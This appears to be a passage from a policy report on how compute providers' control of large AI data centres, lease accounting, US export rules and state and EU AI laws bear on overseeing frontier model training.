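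These pauses are only weak evidence about providers. A laboratory's announcement need not mention its discussions with a cloud company, so a provider could have played an unreported part. When a laboratory pauses voluntarily, its provider has no need to step in. A developer that refused to stop would be a much harder test of what a provider could do and would be willing to do.

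## Who controls a supercomputer built for one laboratory?

The largest AI supercomputers each serve one laboratory or a handful, and several companies may share the provider's role. Different firms own the land and the chips at one site, while at another a single company owns nearly everything and also trains its own models there. A regulator that wanted a provider to keep records or stop a run would first have to find out which company could do so.

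### Four sites in late 2026

The table compares four sites that divide control differently. Sizes are given as the power available for computing equipment. "Probably" and "apparently" mark inferences based on who owns the surrounding layers.

| | Abilene, Texas | Project Rainier, Indiana | Colossus 1 and 2, Memphis area | Monarch, West Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX itself, with Anthropic and Google renting capacity | Anthropic |
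| State | About 824 MW, a quarter of it unconfirmed | About 1,037 MW, running | About 300 MW and 1,246 MW, running and growing | 460 MW agreed, due at the end of 2027 |
| Land | Lancium's campus | Amazon | Apparently SpaceX | Nscale |
| Power supply | Mainly the grid, with a gas plant as backup | Apparently the local utility | SpaceX's own gas turbines and the public grid | Gas plant on site, no grid connection |
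| Chips | Oracle | Amazon | SpaceX, which leases some of them | Nscale |
| Fabric | Probably Oracle | Probably Amazon | Probably SpaceX | Probably Nscale |
| Servers | Oracle runs the hardware; the division of software is not public | Amazon runs the hardware; the division of software is not public | SpaceX for its own work; not public for tenants | Not public |
| Scheduler | Not public; probably OpenAI | Not public | SpaceX for its own work; not public for tenants | Not public |
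| Finance | Oracle for the chips; investment firms are among the site's partners | Amazon | SpaceX, partly through hardware leases | Nscale and its backers, including NVIDIA |
| Commitment | No term announced for this site | Ten years of spending on Amazon's cloud, not tied to this site | Until 2029, with exits at 90 days' notice | Six years |
| Who could switch it off | Oracle, whoever runs the buildings, or for most of the site the grid | Amazon | SpaceX | Nscale |

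Control is most divided at Abilene, the first site of Stargate, a data-centre programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe built the eight buildings on Lancium's campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). Oracle leases the site and runs it for OpenAI, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as partners.

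In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, estimates in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that the last two were running by 1 November. It bases that date on how long an earlier building took, so the date is less certain than the rest.

Reports differ on who operates the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) names Oracle, while Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips but not the operator of the facility. In early 2026, winter weather disrupted the liquid-cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for days. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*, reliability problems strained relations between Oracle and Crusoe, which suggests that Crusoe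 has at least some responsibility for the cooling. The outage also suggests that whoever controls the cooling can stop the chips without access to the servers.

Cutting off the electricity is another way to stop them. Crusoe and Lancium look after the power supply, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reports that the site draws mainly on the regional grid and that Oracle has described the 350-megawatt gas plant next to it as a backup. The plant produces less than half the power the computing equipment alone can use, so most of the site would have to stop if it lost grid power.

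Amazon controls far more of Project Rainier, the cluster it built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. When the $11 billion site opened, *Amazon launches biggest AI data center in Indiana* (Geo News, 2025) reported that Amazon had devoted it to Anthropic, which was already training models there on Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI now ranks it as the second-largest known AI data centre, after Colossus 2. Amazon is investing $33 billion there and at two other Indiana sites, according to *Amazon AWS Breaks Ground On $7BN Data Center In Indiana* (Butler, 2026).

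Amazon designs the chips, so Anthropic presumably needs its help with some of the low-level software that runs on them. Amazon's engineers may therefore know more about Anthropic's work than a company that rents out NVIDIA hardware would, but they don't necessarily receive a list of the jobs Anthropic runs.

The local utility is less independent of Amazon than an ordinary supplier would be. American Electric Power, whose subsidiary Indiana Michigan Power apparently serves New Carlisle, is planning a nuclear plant of up to 960 megawatts with Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy. Most of the output would go to Amazon's data centres, according to etailment's *Amazon* (2026).

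The Colossus sites belong to SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, attributes the company's fast development of the Grok models to "owning the compute infrastructure". But SpaceX also leases some hardware from a firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on its board. SpaceWar puts the payments at about $20.2 billion.

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA processors. SpaceX had found that the site's mix of chip types made it inefficient for training Grok, and Anthropic planned to use it mainly for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

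Anthropic's agreements also cover part of Colossus 2. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Google has a similar agreement for about 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month, which either side can end with the same notice after December 2026. The newsletter robonomics estimates in *SpaceX* that the two tenants together lease more than a third of the 550,000 GPUs then at Colossus 2.

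The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public utility, could reduce Colossus 2's power but probably couldn't shut the site down, because SpaceX can generate much of its own electricity. On-site gas turbines and batteries ran Colossus 2 before TVA connected it to the grid around the start of December 2026. Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm that figure, according to Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*. IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网* reported that SpaceX plans to use a dedicated gas plant as the main source.

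The Monarch campus is still a plan. Nscale, a cloud company much smaller than Amazon or Google, is to install NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips there and rent the capacity to Anthropic for $45 billion over six years. CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion* attributes these terms to one unnamed person. Nscale owns the campus and will power it by burning gas on site (Kobie, 2026, in *Reports*). By October, the two companies were discussing a second building of the same size, and Anthropic had the right of first refusal on a third, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026).

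Anthropic has also rented a campus directly from TeraWulf, a data-centre company, in Hawesville, Kentucky. ServerNews' *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) put the price at $19 billion over 20 years for up to 401 megawatts, starting in the second half of 2027. The prices suggest that the two contracts cover different things:

Monarch: $45 billion ÷ 460 MW ÷ 6 years ≈ $16.3 million per megawatt per year

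Hawesville: $19 billion ÷ 401 MW ÷ 20 years ≈ $2.4 million per megawatt per year

Anthropic will pay about seven times as much per megawatt at Monarch, where Nscale supplies the chips, as at Hawesville. The Hawesville price is close to the price at Beacon Point, Hut 8's Texas campus, where a tenant agreed to pay $9.8 billion over 15 years for 352 megawatts and install its own machines, according to CNA's *Hut 8 signs about $10 billion AI data center lease in Texas*. That comes to about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. Hawesville therefore looks like colocation, with TeraWulf as the landlord.

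### What lease accounting reveals about control

Accountants have their own test of who controls rented equipment. Under both the US standard, ASC 842, and the international standard, IFRS 16, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. To have that control, the customer must obtain substantially all the economic benefit of using the asset and have the right to direct its use, which mainly means deciding how and for what purpose to use it.

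An asset is not "identified" if the supplier can readily replace it with another throughout the contract and would gain financially from doing so. Swapping a broken server for a working one doesn't count as such a replacement. Part of an asset's capacity is not normally an identified asset either, unless it is physically separate or amounts to substantially all of the capacity.

A virtual machine that the provider can move between shared servers would usually fail the test. A bare-metal lease of particular servers would probably pass, because the customer has sole use of them and decides what they compute. A managed cluster could pass too. If Anthropic rented a fixed set of servers and chose which models to train on them, it would direct their use even if the provider maintained the scheduler.

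In its disclosures, SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic and Google "Cloud Services Agreements", but the accounting depends on details that the name leaves out. The Google agreement specifies about 110,000 GPUs. If SpaceX can move Google to different GPUs whenever that is profitable, Google may be buying a service rather than leasing hardware. Anthropic's exclusive use of Colossus 1 looks more like a lease, since SpaceX would find it hard to substitute another whole data centre.

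An agreement that passes the test may still count as a short lease in the accounts. Under both standards, a lease is enforceable only until each side can leave without the other's permission and without a significant penalty. If no such penalty applies, the enforceable period of the Anthropic agreement could be as short as 90 days. A customer may keep leases of 12 months or less off its balance sheet, even very large ones.

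The exits also affect how much revenue SpaceX can count on. If the two agreements ran to their final dates, the months at full price would bring in:

35 months × $1.25 billion + 33 months × $0.92 billion ≈ $74 billion

But the cloud agreements SpaceX signed that quarter carried only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE. The exit clauses probably explain the difference. They also matter to a regulator, because SpaceX could end the arrangement fairly soon without proving any wrongdoing, which a provider with a firm long-term contract might be unable to do.

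If a provider's audited accounts treat a contract as a lease, the regulator has evidence that the customer decides what the equipment is used for. The regulator could use the accounts to find contracts where the provider is unlikely to have a job list. The accounts would not show who administers the scheduler or which model the customer is training.

They also wouldn't settle who can switch the equipment off. In one example published with the standards, a customer charters a ship and the owner supplies the crew. The customer has a lease because it decides what the ship carries and where it goes, even though the crew could stop the engines. A provider can likewise keep control of the power switch and management controllers of servers whose use the customer directs. Limits that protect the supplier's property or keep the supplier within the law don't by themselves prevent a contract from being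 a lease, so a provider could forbid unlawful training in a contract that its accountants still treated as one.

The test also applies separately to each asset. Oracle can lease a building at Abilene and own the chips inside, while SpaceX can direct the use of chips that belong to the firm run by Gracias. A regulator that looked only for the chips' owner might identify a finance company with no staff on the site.

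### What a single tenant makes easier

A site this large is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of each building at Abilene without needing access to the servers, using satellite and drone images, the site's cooling equipment, regulatory filings and company statements. A regulator with legal powers could also demand electricity records and inspect the site.

Size alone can settle whether a tenant is capable of a run above a legal threshold. Epoch AI puts Abilene's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s. At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would do 10^26 operations in:

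10^26 ÷ (1.02 million × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 248,000 seconds, or just under three days

A regulator therefore doesn't need a job list to know that OpenAI could exceed that threshold at Abilene. On the basis of the site alone, it could require OpenAI to report its runs, and it could use the provider's records to check that OpenAI had counted all the hardware.

Cruder ways of stopping a customer also do less collateral damage at a site with only one customer. A power cut at New Carlisle would mainly affect Anthropic and the people who use its models, though the effects could still be severe. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 to relieve a shortage of capacity for its paying users, so switching it off would disrupt its services and do little to stop a training run elsewhere.

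These advantages depend on knowing who the tenant is. Hut 8 has leased 704 megawatts at Beacon Point to a customer it has not named (CNA, *Hut 8 signs $9.8 billion AI data center lease*). In December 2026, it announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with a "developer of frontier AI models" and named neither the tenant nor the site (Faisal, 2026, *Hut 8 Signs 18-Year, $7.2 Billion AI Data Center Lease*). Hut 8 knows who signed each lease, and a regulator could ask, but outside researchers may find a huge data centre without learning whose models it runs.

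The company that signs a lease may not be the one that uses the chips, as with the GPUs that IREN leases to Microsoft. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Lambda, another GPU cloud, $35 billion to use a Texas data centre of about 350 megawatts that Hut 8 is developing. Lambda will install the NVIDIA chips, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026). Each of the two leases at Beacon Point is about that size, so Anthropic could be the user of a site that Hut 8 has leased to an intermediary.

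An owner can also add tenants to a site it built for one developer. Colossus 2 trains Grok and provides capacity to Anthropic, and it may also house Google's GPUs. A meter on the whole site would combine their work. SpaceX would need separate readings for each tenant's machines, and a regulator would need a way to check that SpaceX had divided them correctly.

### What a single tenant makes harder

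A provider that suspends a site's only customer has no other customer there to pay for it. How much the provider loses depends partly on how easily it can use the hardware for something else. Amazon says it has more than 100,000 customers for its Trainium chips and uses them to run most of the inference for Bedrock, its service for using AI models. It could probably find other work for some of New Carlisle's chips, but a gigawatt is a lot of capacity to reuse at once, and some of Bedrock's demand is for Anthropic's own models.

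SpaceX has its own models to train, so it could take back the capacity it rents out at Colossus 2 and use it immediately. Colossus 1 would be less useful to SpaceX, which rented it out partly because of its mix of chips. Nscale would be in a weaker position because the first Monarch contract accounts for about 44% of its $103 billion in contracted business, and its prospectus names Anthropic and Microsoft as its expected major customers.

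Demand for large sites can reduce these losses. OpenAI decided against expanding at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the neighbouring project later that month. Most of this capacity was unbuilt, though, and Microsoft could plan its own buildings and power plant. A provider with a data centre full of machines would first have to wipe them and reconnect the network, so the hardware could be idle for weeks even if the provider found a buyer quickly.

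A laboratory cannot easily replace a site as large as New Carlisle, so a threat to shut it down would put more pressure on Anthropic than a threat to shut down a small cluster. But the provider and the laboratory both know how much they would lose in a shutdown, so they have a strong reason to settle any dispute privately, and a regulator might never hear of it.

### When the provider has invested in the laboratory

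Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic. It had invested $8 billion before it announced another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more if certain commercial milestones are met, so its total investment could reach $33 billion. In the same announcement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, an average of more than $10 billion a year.

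A shutdown at New Carlisle would cost Amazon some of those fees and probably reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic. An ordinary provider would lose only the fees. But the investment could also give Amazon a reason to intervene, if it believed that a dangerous model would do Anthropic lasting harm. As a shareholder and supplier, it could privately press for a pause without cutting Anthropic off. That might prevent an accident, but it would not give a regulator independent verification, because Amazon would still have a financial interest in what it reported.

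Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and still owns about 27% of the company. OpenAI now also uses other providers, including Oracle at Abilene, so Microsoft has less influence over any one run. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) expects Oracle to own the hardware at five of OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites and SoftBank at the other two. SoftBank is also a large investor in OpenAI, so the provider at those two sites would have the same conflict of interest as Amazon.

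NVIDIA backs Nscale and Lambda, both of which are to supply Anthropic with NVIDIA chips, so it has its own reasons to want their machines fully used. It also gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit to help keep AMD's competing chips out of the proposed expansion at Abilene, according to Tom's Hardware's account of a Bloomberg report.

Competition authorities have looked at some of these ties. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK Competition and Markets Authority into partnerships between AI companies and large cloud providers. Heim and colleagues expected oversight duties to have a limited effect on competition because the duties would apply to only a few very large providers and customers. But a provider's reports on its customers would be less credible if it owned shares in one of them and competed with another.

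SpaceX has the second problem. It trains Grok, which competes with Anthropic's models, and it may be able to learn about Anthropic's work from power and network measurements. A rival provider might be too willing to report a tenant, or might apply what it learned to its own research. Anthropic would have good reason to restrict SpaceX's access to the servers as far as it could. But SpaceX also has a financial reason not to antagonize Anthropic, since one customer, apparently Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of its revenue in a single quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

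### When the developer is its own provider

SpaceX is both the developer and the provider for Grok's training at Colossus 2, so it can read the job list and stop any run. A regulator would have difficulty finding a separate record, because nobody else has a reason to keep one and SpaceX doesn't need invoices or contracts for its own use of the computer.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories with their own data centres, or exclusive partnerships with a large provider, present "complex challenges for regulatory oversight". They propose that a company should not be able to escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal use or by failing to list itself as a customer. SpaceX would then have to record Grok's use of Colossus as though Grok were an outside client. This would close a loophole in the rules, but SpaceX would still supply both the declaration and the evidence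 for it.

Some outsiders have information about Colossus. SpaceX told prospective investors that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and companies face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. Its reported computing capacity rose from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* gives chip counts for both sites, based largely on Musk's statements. These disclosures do not show how many operations SpaceX has run to train Grok 5.

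The electricity supply gives outsiders some influence as well as information. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) describes dozens of temporary gas turbines at the expanding project and the fights over their permits and pollution. In February 2026, environmental and civil rights groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 turbines they said had no permit. The company later obtained a permit for 41 turbines, and Mississippi regulators said in November that they would uphold it. Colossus 2 kept growing in the meantime, and three consecutive 90-day training runs could have fit between the notice and that decision.

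A developer can become an independent provider by renting out its hardware, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. A laboratory that used to rent computing may no longer have an independent provider once it starts to run its own. If Anthropic buys the chips for Hawesville, it will control everything there except the building and its power. TeraWulf will then have no record of which chips Anthropic has installed unless the lease requires one.

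## Do rules for cloud providers cover bare-metal and dedicated leases?

Most US rules and bills on renting computing power are broad enough to cover a bare-metal lease. They work best there when they depend only on who the customer is and how many chips it has, since the provider knows both without seeing any jobs, and they work badly when they depend on what the customer is training. By December 2026, the main binding US rule was an export control on data centres abroad, while the main laws on frontier AI imposed duties on developers.

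### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, proposed that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report some of the AI models those customers trained. The proposal applied to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing resources on which customers can run their own software, including operating systems. The definition expressly included machines dedicated to one customer, such as bare-metal servers. The proposal would probably not have covered colocation landlords, who supply space and power but no computers.

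According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, a provider would have had to report that a training run existed and give the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. A bare-metal provider has most of this from the contract and the invoices. It can also log the IP addresses that connect to the leased machines, although a private tunnel would hide those of individual users.

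Deciding which training runs to report was difficult. A run was reportable only if its model met a technical test and could help with malicious cyber activity, such as denial-of-service attacks or social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). One way to meet the test was to be a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters.

A bare-metal provider might be able to estimate a model's parameter count from the size of its checkpoints in provider-run storage, but couldn't tell from that size whether the model can write malicious code. Lu points out that the draft did not explain how to determine a model's capabilities and left that to the Secretary of Commerce.

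The draft defined a training run as a customer's transaction with a provider to train an AI model, so a bare-metal lease could itself have counted as a run. A provider that knew its customer had leased 4,000 servers for training would not have needed a list of the customer's jobs to report it. But if the customer trained four models during the lease, the provider might have reported only one transaction.

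According to Lu, the duty to report applied only when the provider knew about the training, and the draft did not require providers to monitor customers. A provider that maintains the scheduler on a managed cluster might find it hard to claim ignorance, but a bare-metal provider that never asked about the customer's plans could have had very little to report.

BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposal. Lu still called it a draft in autumn 2025, and in June 2026 CNAS found that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. By then, the training reports had lost their legal basis, Executive Order 14110. The customer checks also rested on an order from the end of Trump's first term, so BIS might be able to revive them separately. Even a final rule would have covered only foreign customers, so it would have left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's own leases.

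### Why renting a chip was not clearly an export

Export controls traditionally apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad. A company that rents a GPU in another country sends it instructions and receives results, but the GPU stays where it is. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), traces this position to opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

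The reasoning fits bare metal less well than it fits a virtual machine. A bare-metal customer has sole use of particular servers and may control them enough for an accountant to call the contract a lease. But the provider still owns the servers and keeps them in its own building.

In October 2023, BIS restricted shipments of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips may have reached China illegally, but Chinese companies could apparently rent others without breaking the rules as BIS then enforced them.

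IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies may have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's total advanced AI computing power by about 60%. The 670,000 figure covers all kinds of rental, and the share on bare metal is unknown.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. The House passed its version by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Neither version would itself require a provider to check its customers or apply for a licence, but both would give BIS the power to write such rules.

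The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), is the broader one. It covers a foreign person's access to a controlled item through any network connection from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It applies regardless of who runs the operating system or the scheduler.

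The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), or S. 3519, would also require the user to be connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and to gain access from outside the United States. The Secretary must determine that the use has already "demonstrated a serious risk". Examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, or one that evades human control by deception. A bare-metal provider couldn't recognise such a model, but the bill leaves that judgement to the Secretary. The power would expire after ten years.

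The Senate bill also covers only access through a "cloud infrastructure service". It defines that term using the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) definition of infrastructure as a service, which is close to the one in the 2024 proposal. An ordinary bare-metal lease fits that definition, and IAPS reads the bill as covering such leases.

IAPS calls the definition too narrow because it leaves out managed platforms, on which customers train models with the provider's tools. The Senate bill could therefore omit services that let providers see much more than they can under the leases it covers, where they see least. IAPS recommends adding "platform as a service", as NIST defines it, including managed services for training AI models. A product such as CoreWeave's managed Slurm could be hard to classify under the current text because the customer controls much of the software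 and the provider maintains the rest.

It is less certain that the rules cover a whole-site lease. NIST includes infrastructure as a service in cloud computing, which it associates with pooled resources, self-service and capacity that can grow or shrink quickly. A six-year lease of every chip on a campus has few of these features, so a provider could argue that it is renting out equipment rather than selling a cloud service. The government could reply that NIST also recognises private clouds, which serve one organisation and may belong to a third party. The House text avoids this dispute because a network connection is enough for it to apply.

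The Senate text probably doesn't apply to colocation, because the customer owns the computers and the landlord provides no cloud service. The House text could apply when foreign staff log in to their own company's servers from another country. The gap matters less for data centres abroad, since existing rules restrict shipments of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a third country.

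The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site The Lobby. ABP Live reported in *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* that the Senate had still not passed it as of mid-November 2026. Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless one becomes law first.

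### The export rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then acted without waiting for Congress. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, which include China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

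The rule measures capacity in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

989.5 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,832 TPP

A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to the restricted companies. National Law Review calculates that reaching this threshold takes 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so the threshold covers customers far too small to train a frontier model.

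A capacity threshold suits bare metal because the provider can apply it with an inventory and a customer list. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work, so a customer can't avoid the threshold just by splitting a cluster between two sites.

If a foreign data centre starts serving a restricted company above the threshold after the sale, its owner or operator needs permission even though the chips never move, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them.

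BIS also requires a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A bare-metal provider that knows too little about its tenants could therefore have trouble buying more chips, whereas under the 2024 proposal it might not have had to report anything.

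Some parts of the rule still require knowing what the customer is running. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers. If the customer runs the scheduler, the provider can ask the customer to promise to run nothing else, but has no simple way to check. Power readings might reveal that the customer is training a model, but recommender systems need training too, so this would not show whether the exemption applies.

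The rule can also apply when a customer with no Chinese owner trains models for a Chinese company. The provider might learn this from the tenant's job list or contracts, but not from its own measurements. It can reduce the risk by asking the tenant who its clients are and writing the answer into the lease.

The table compares how each text would treat the main arrangements, assuming that the customer belongs to a group the text covers.

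| Arrangement | 2024 proposal | House bill | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-metal lease | Yes, by name | Yes | Yes | Yes, if abroad and above the threshold |
| Managed training platform | Depends on the customer's control of the software | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if abroad and above the threshold |
| Colocation with the customer's own chips | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not | Mainly a matter for existing rules on shipping chips to the customer |
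| Whole-site lease with the provider's chips | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if abroad and above the threshold |

The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could still lease bare-metal servers in Texas without triggering the rule. The 2024 proposal would have required the US provider to identify that company, and the Senate bill would let BIS regulate the company's access from abroad.

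The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate remote access. A provider that challenged the rule could cite that support and BIS's earlier advice. BIS could answer that it is regulating what happens to exported chips, which is closer to its traditional role than regulating a cloud service.

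### A Chinese customer on a cluster in Japan

Press reports have linked the Chinese technology company Tencent to a large cluster in Japan run by Datasection. A simplified example with invented numbers shows which rules could apply to a lease of this kind. Suppose a Japanese operator imported 10,000 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in 2025 and leased 6,000 of them to a Chinese company as bare metal.

The operator knows the customer and the number of GPUs, but not which models the customer trains. At about 36,000 TPP per GPU, the leased capacity is:

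6,000 × 36,000 = 216 million TPP, or 18 times the new threshold

In 2025, the operator's lawyers could have relied on BIS's published advice that renting out computing was not an export. BIS now interprets its 2023 rule differently. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS considers chips to be "for" a Chinese company if that company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's computing. The customer in this example has 60%, so BIS could say that the seller needed a licence if the seller knew of the planned lease when it shipped the chips.

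BIS says that this was always the rule and that companies in violation should report themselves. National Law Review treats the new reading as retroactive, and a company that relied on the earlier advice could reasonably complain. The older rule at least suits a dedicated lease, because the provider can calculate a tenant's share of the site from its own inventory.

If the Chinese company leased 4,000 of the GPUs, its 40% share would be below the older limit. The leased capacity would still be 144 million TPP, so the operator would need a licence under the November rule to continue the lease. ABP Live, citing CNBC, reports that NVIDIA has said it won't sell chips to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. An operator could stay within that limit and still far exceed the November rule's threshold.

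If a Japanese intermediary signed the lease and gave the Chinese company a login, the operator's customer file would contain only the intermediary's name. The November rule covers this indirect access, but enforcement would depend on what the operator learned from its checks. "Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so evidence such as payments from China could be enough. The operator might also notice connections from China, unless the users routed their traffic through another country.

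The United States can pressure the operator even though it is foreign. BIS claims authority over advanced US chips after they leave the country, and an operator that lost access to American suppliers would have trouble expanding. But those suppliers can pass on only what the operator tells them, so a false customer declaration could go unnoticed for a long time.

### California's vetoed duties on cluster operators

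Export rules concern who uses the chips. California's SB 1047 would have put safety duties on operators of large computing clusters as well as AI developers, and it would have covered domestic customers too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The bill defined a computing cluster as networked machines with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Executive Order 14110. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about half as many in 8-bit. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

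| Duty in SB 1047 | Could a bare-metal provider do it? |
|---|---|
| Record the customer's identity, contact details and means of payment | Yes, before the lease begins |
| Ask for the business purpose and assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model | It could ask, but would have limited means of checking |
| Repeat the checks before each use if the customer returns | Only for new or renewed leases, since it can't see each job |
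| Keep IP addresses and times of access | Yes for connections through its network, though tunnels can hide the real users |
| Keep records of its compliance for seven years | Yes |
| Be able to shut down promptly the resources a customer uses to train or run models | Yes, by cutting off whole servers |

The shutdown duty suited bare metal well because it applied to the customer's computing resources, not to a particular model. A provider could have met it by using the management controllers or the power supply. The bill required the operator to have this capability but did not specify when to use it. A provider bound by a contract such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI would still have needed a legal order or another permitted reason to suspend the service.

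The bill was weaker for other arrangements. In colocation, the tenant operates the cluster, so the landlord would have had no obvious duty. A developer that trained on its own cluster would have had no outside customer to check, but it would still have had the bill's separate duties for developers. These included being able to shut down its own models, which is a more precise control than any a bare-metal provider can offer.

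### Duties on developers

The laws that followed mostly don't cover compute providers. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The largest must also publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also places its safety and reporting duties on large developers. Neither law requires a compute provider to identify its customers, report their training runs or be able to shut those runs down.

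In the EU AI Act, "provider" means the company that develops an AI model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will, and must then assess and reduce the risks. A company that only leases out the servers has no such duty to report the training run.

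There is a good argument for the law to put these duties on the developer rather than the provider when the lease is bare-metal, because the developer knows what its model can do and, with the job records, has better records than the provider.

Under the newer laws, a regulator would depend heavily on the developer's own account. It may still be able to seek evidence in an investigation, but the provider has no routine duty to create or send that evidence. SB 1047 would have let the regulator compare a developer's declaration with the provider's records of the customer and the lease. This difference matters most when a developer fails to declare a model.

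Some companies both develop models and rent out computers. SpaceX, for example, can have duties under those laws as the developer of Grok, but the laws do not require it to report on Anthropic's use of Colossus.

### Could the government require a provider to monitor its customers?

A US law that required closer monitoring could face a constitutional challenge. The Fourth Amendment limits unreasonable searches by the government, but not searches that a company makes for its own reasons. But if a company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as a government agent. Lu argues that this could happen if a law made providers examine customers' training data or models that the providers had no business reason to examine.

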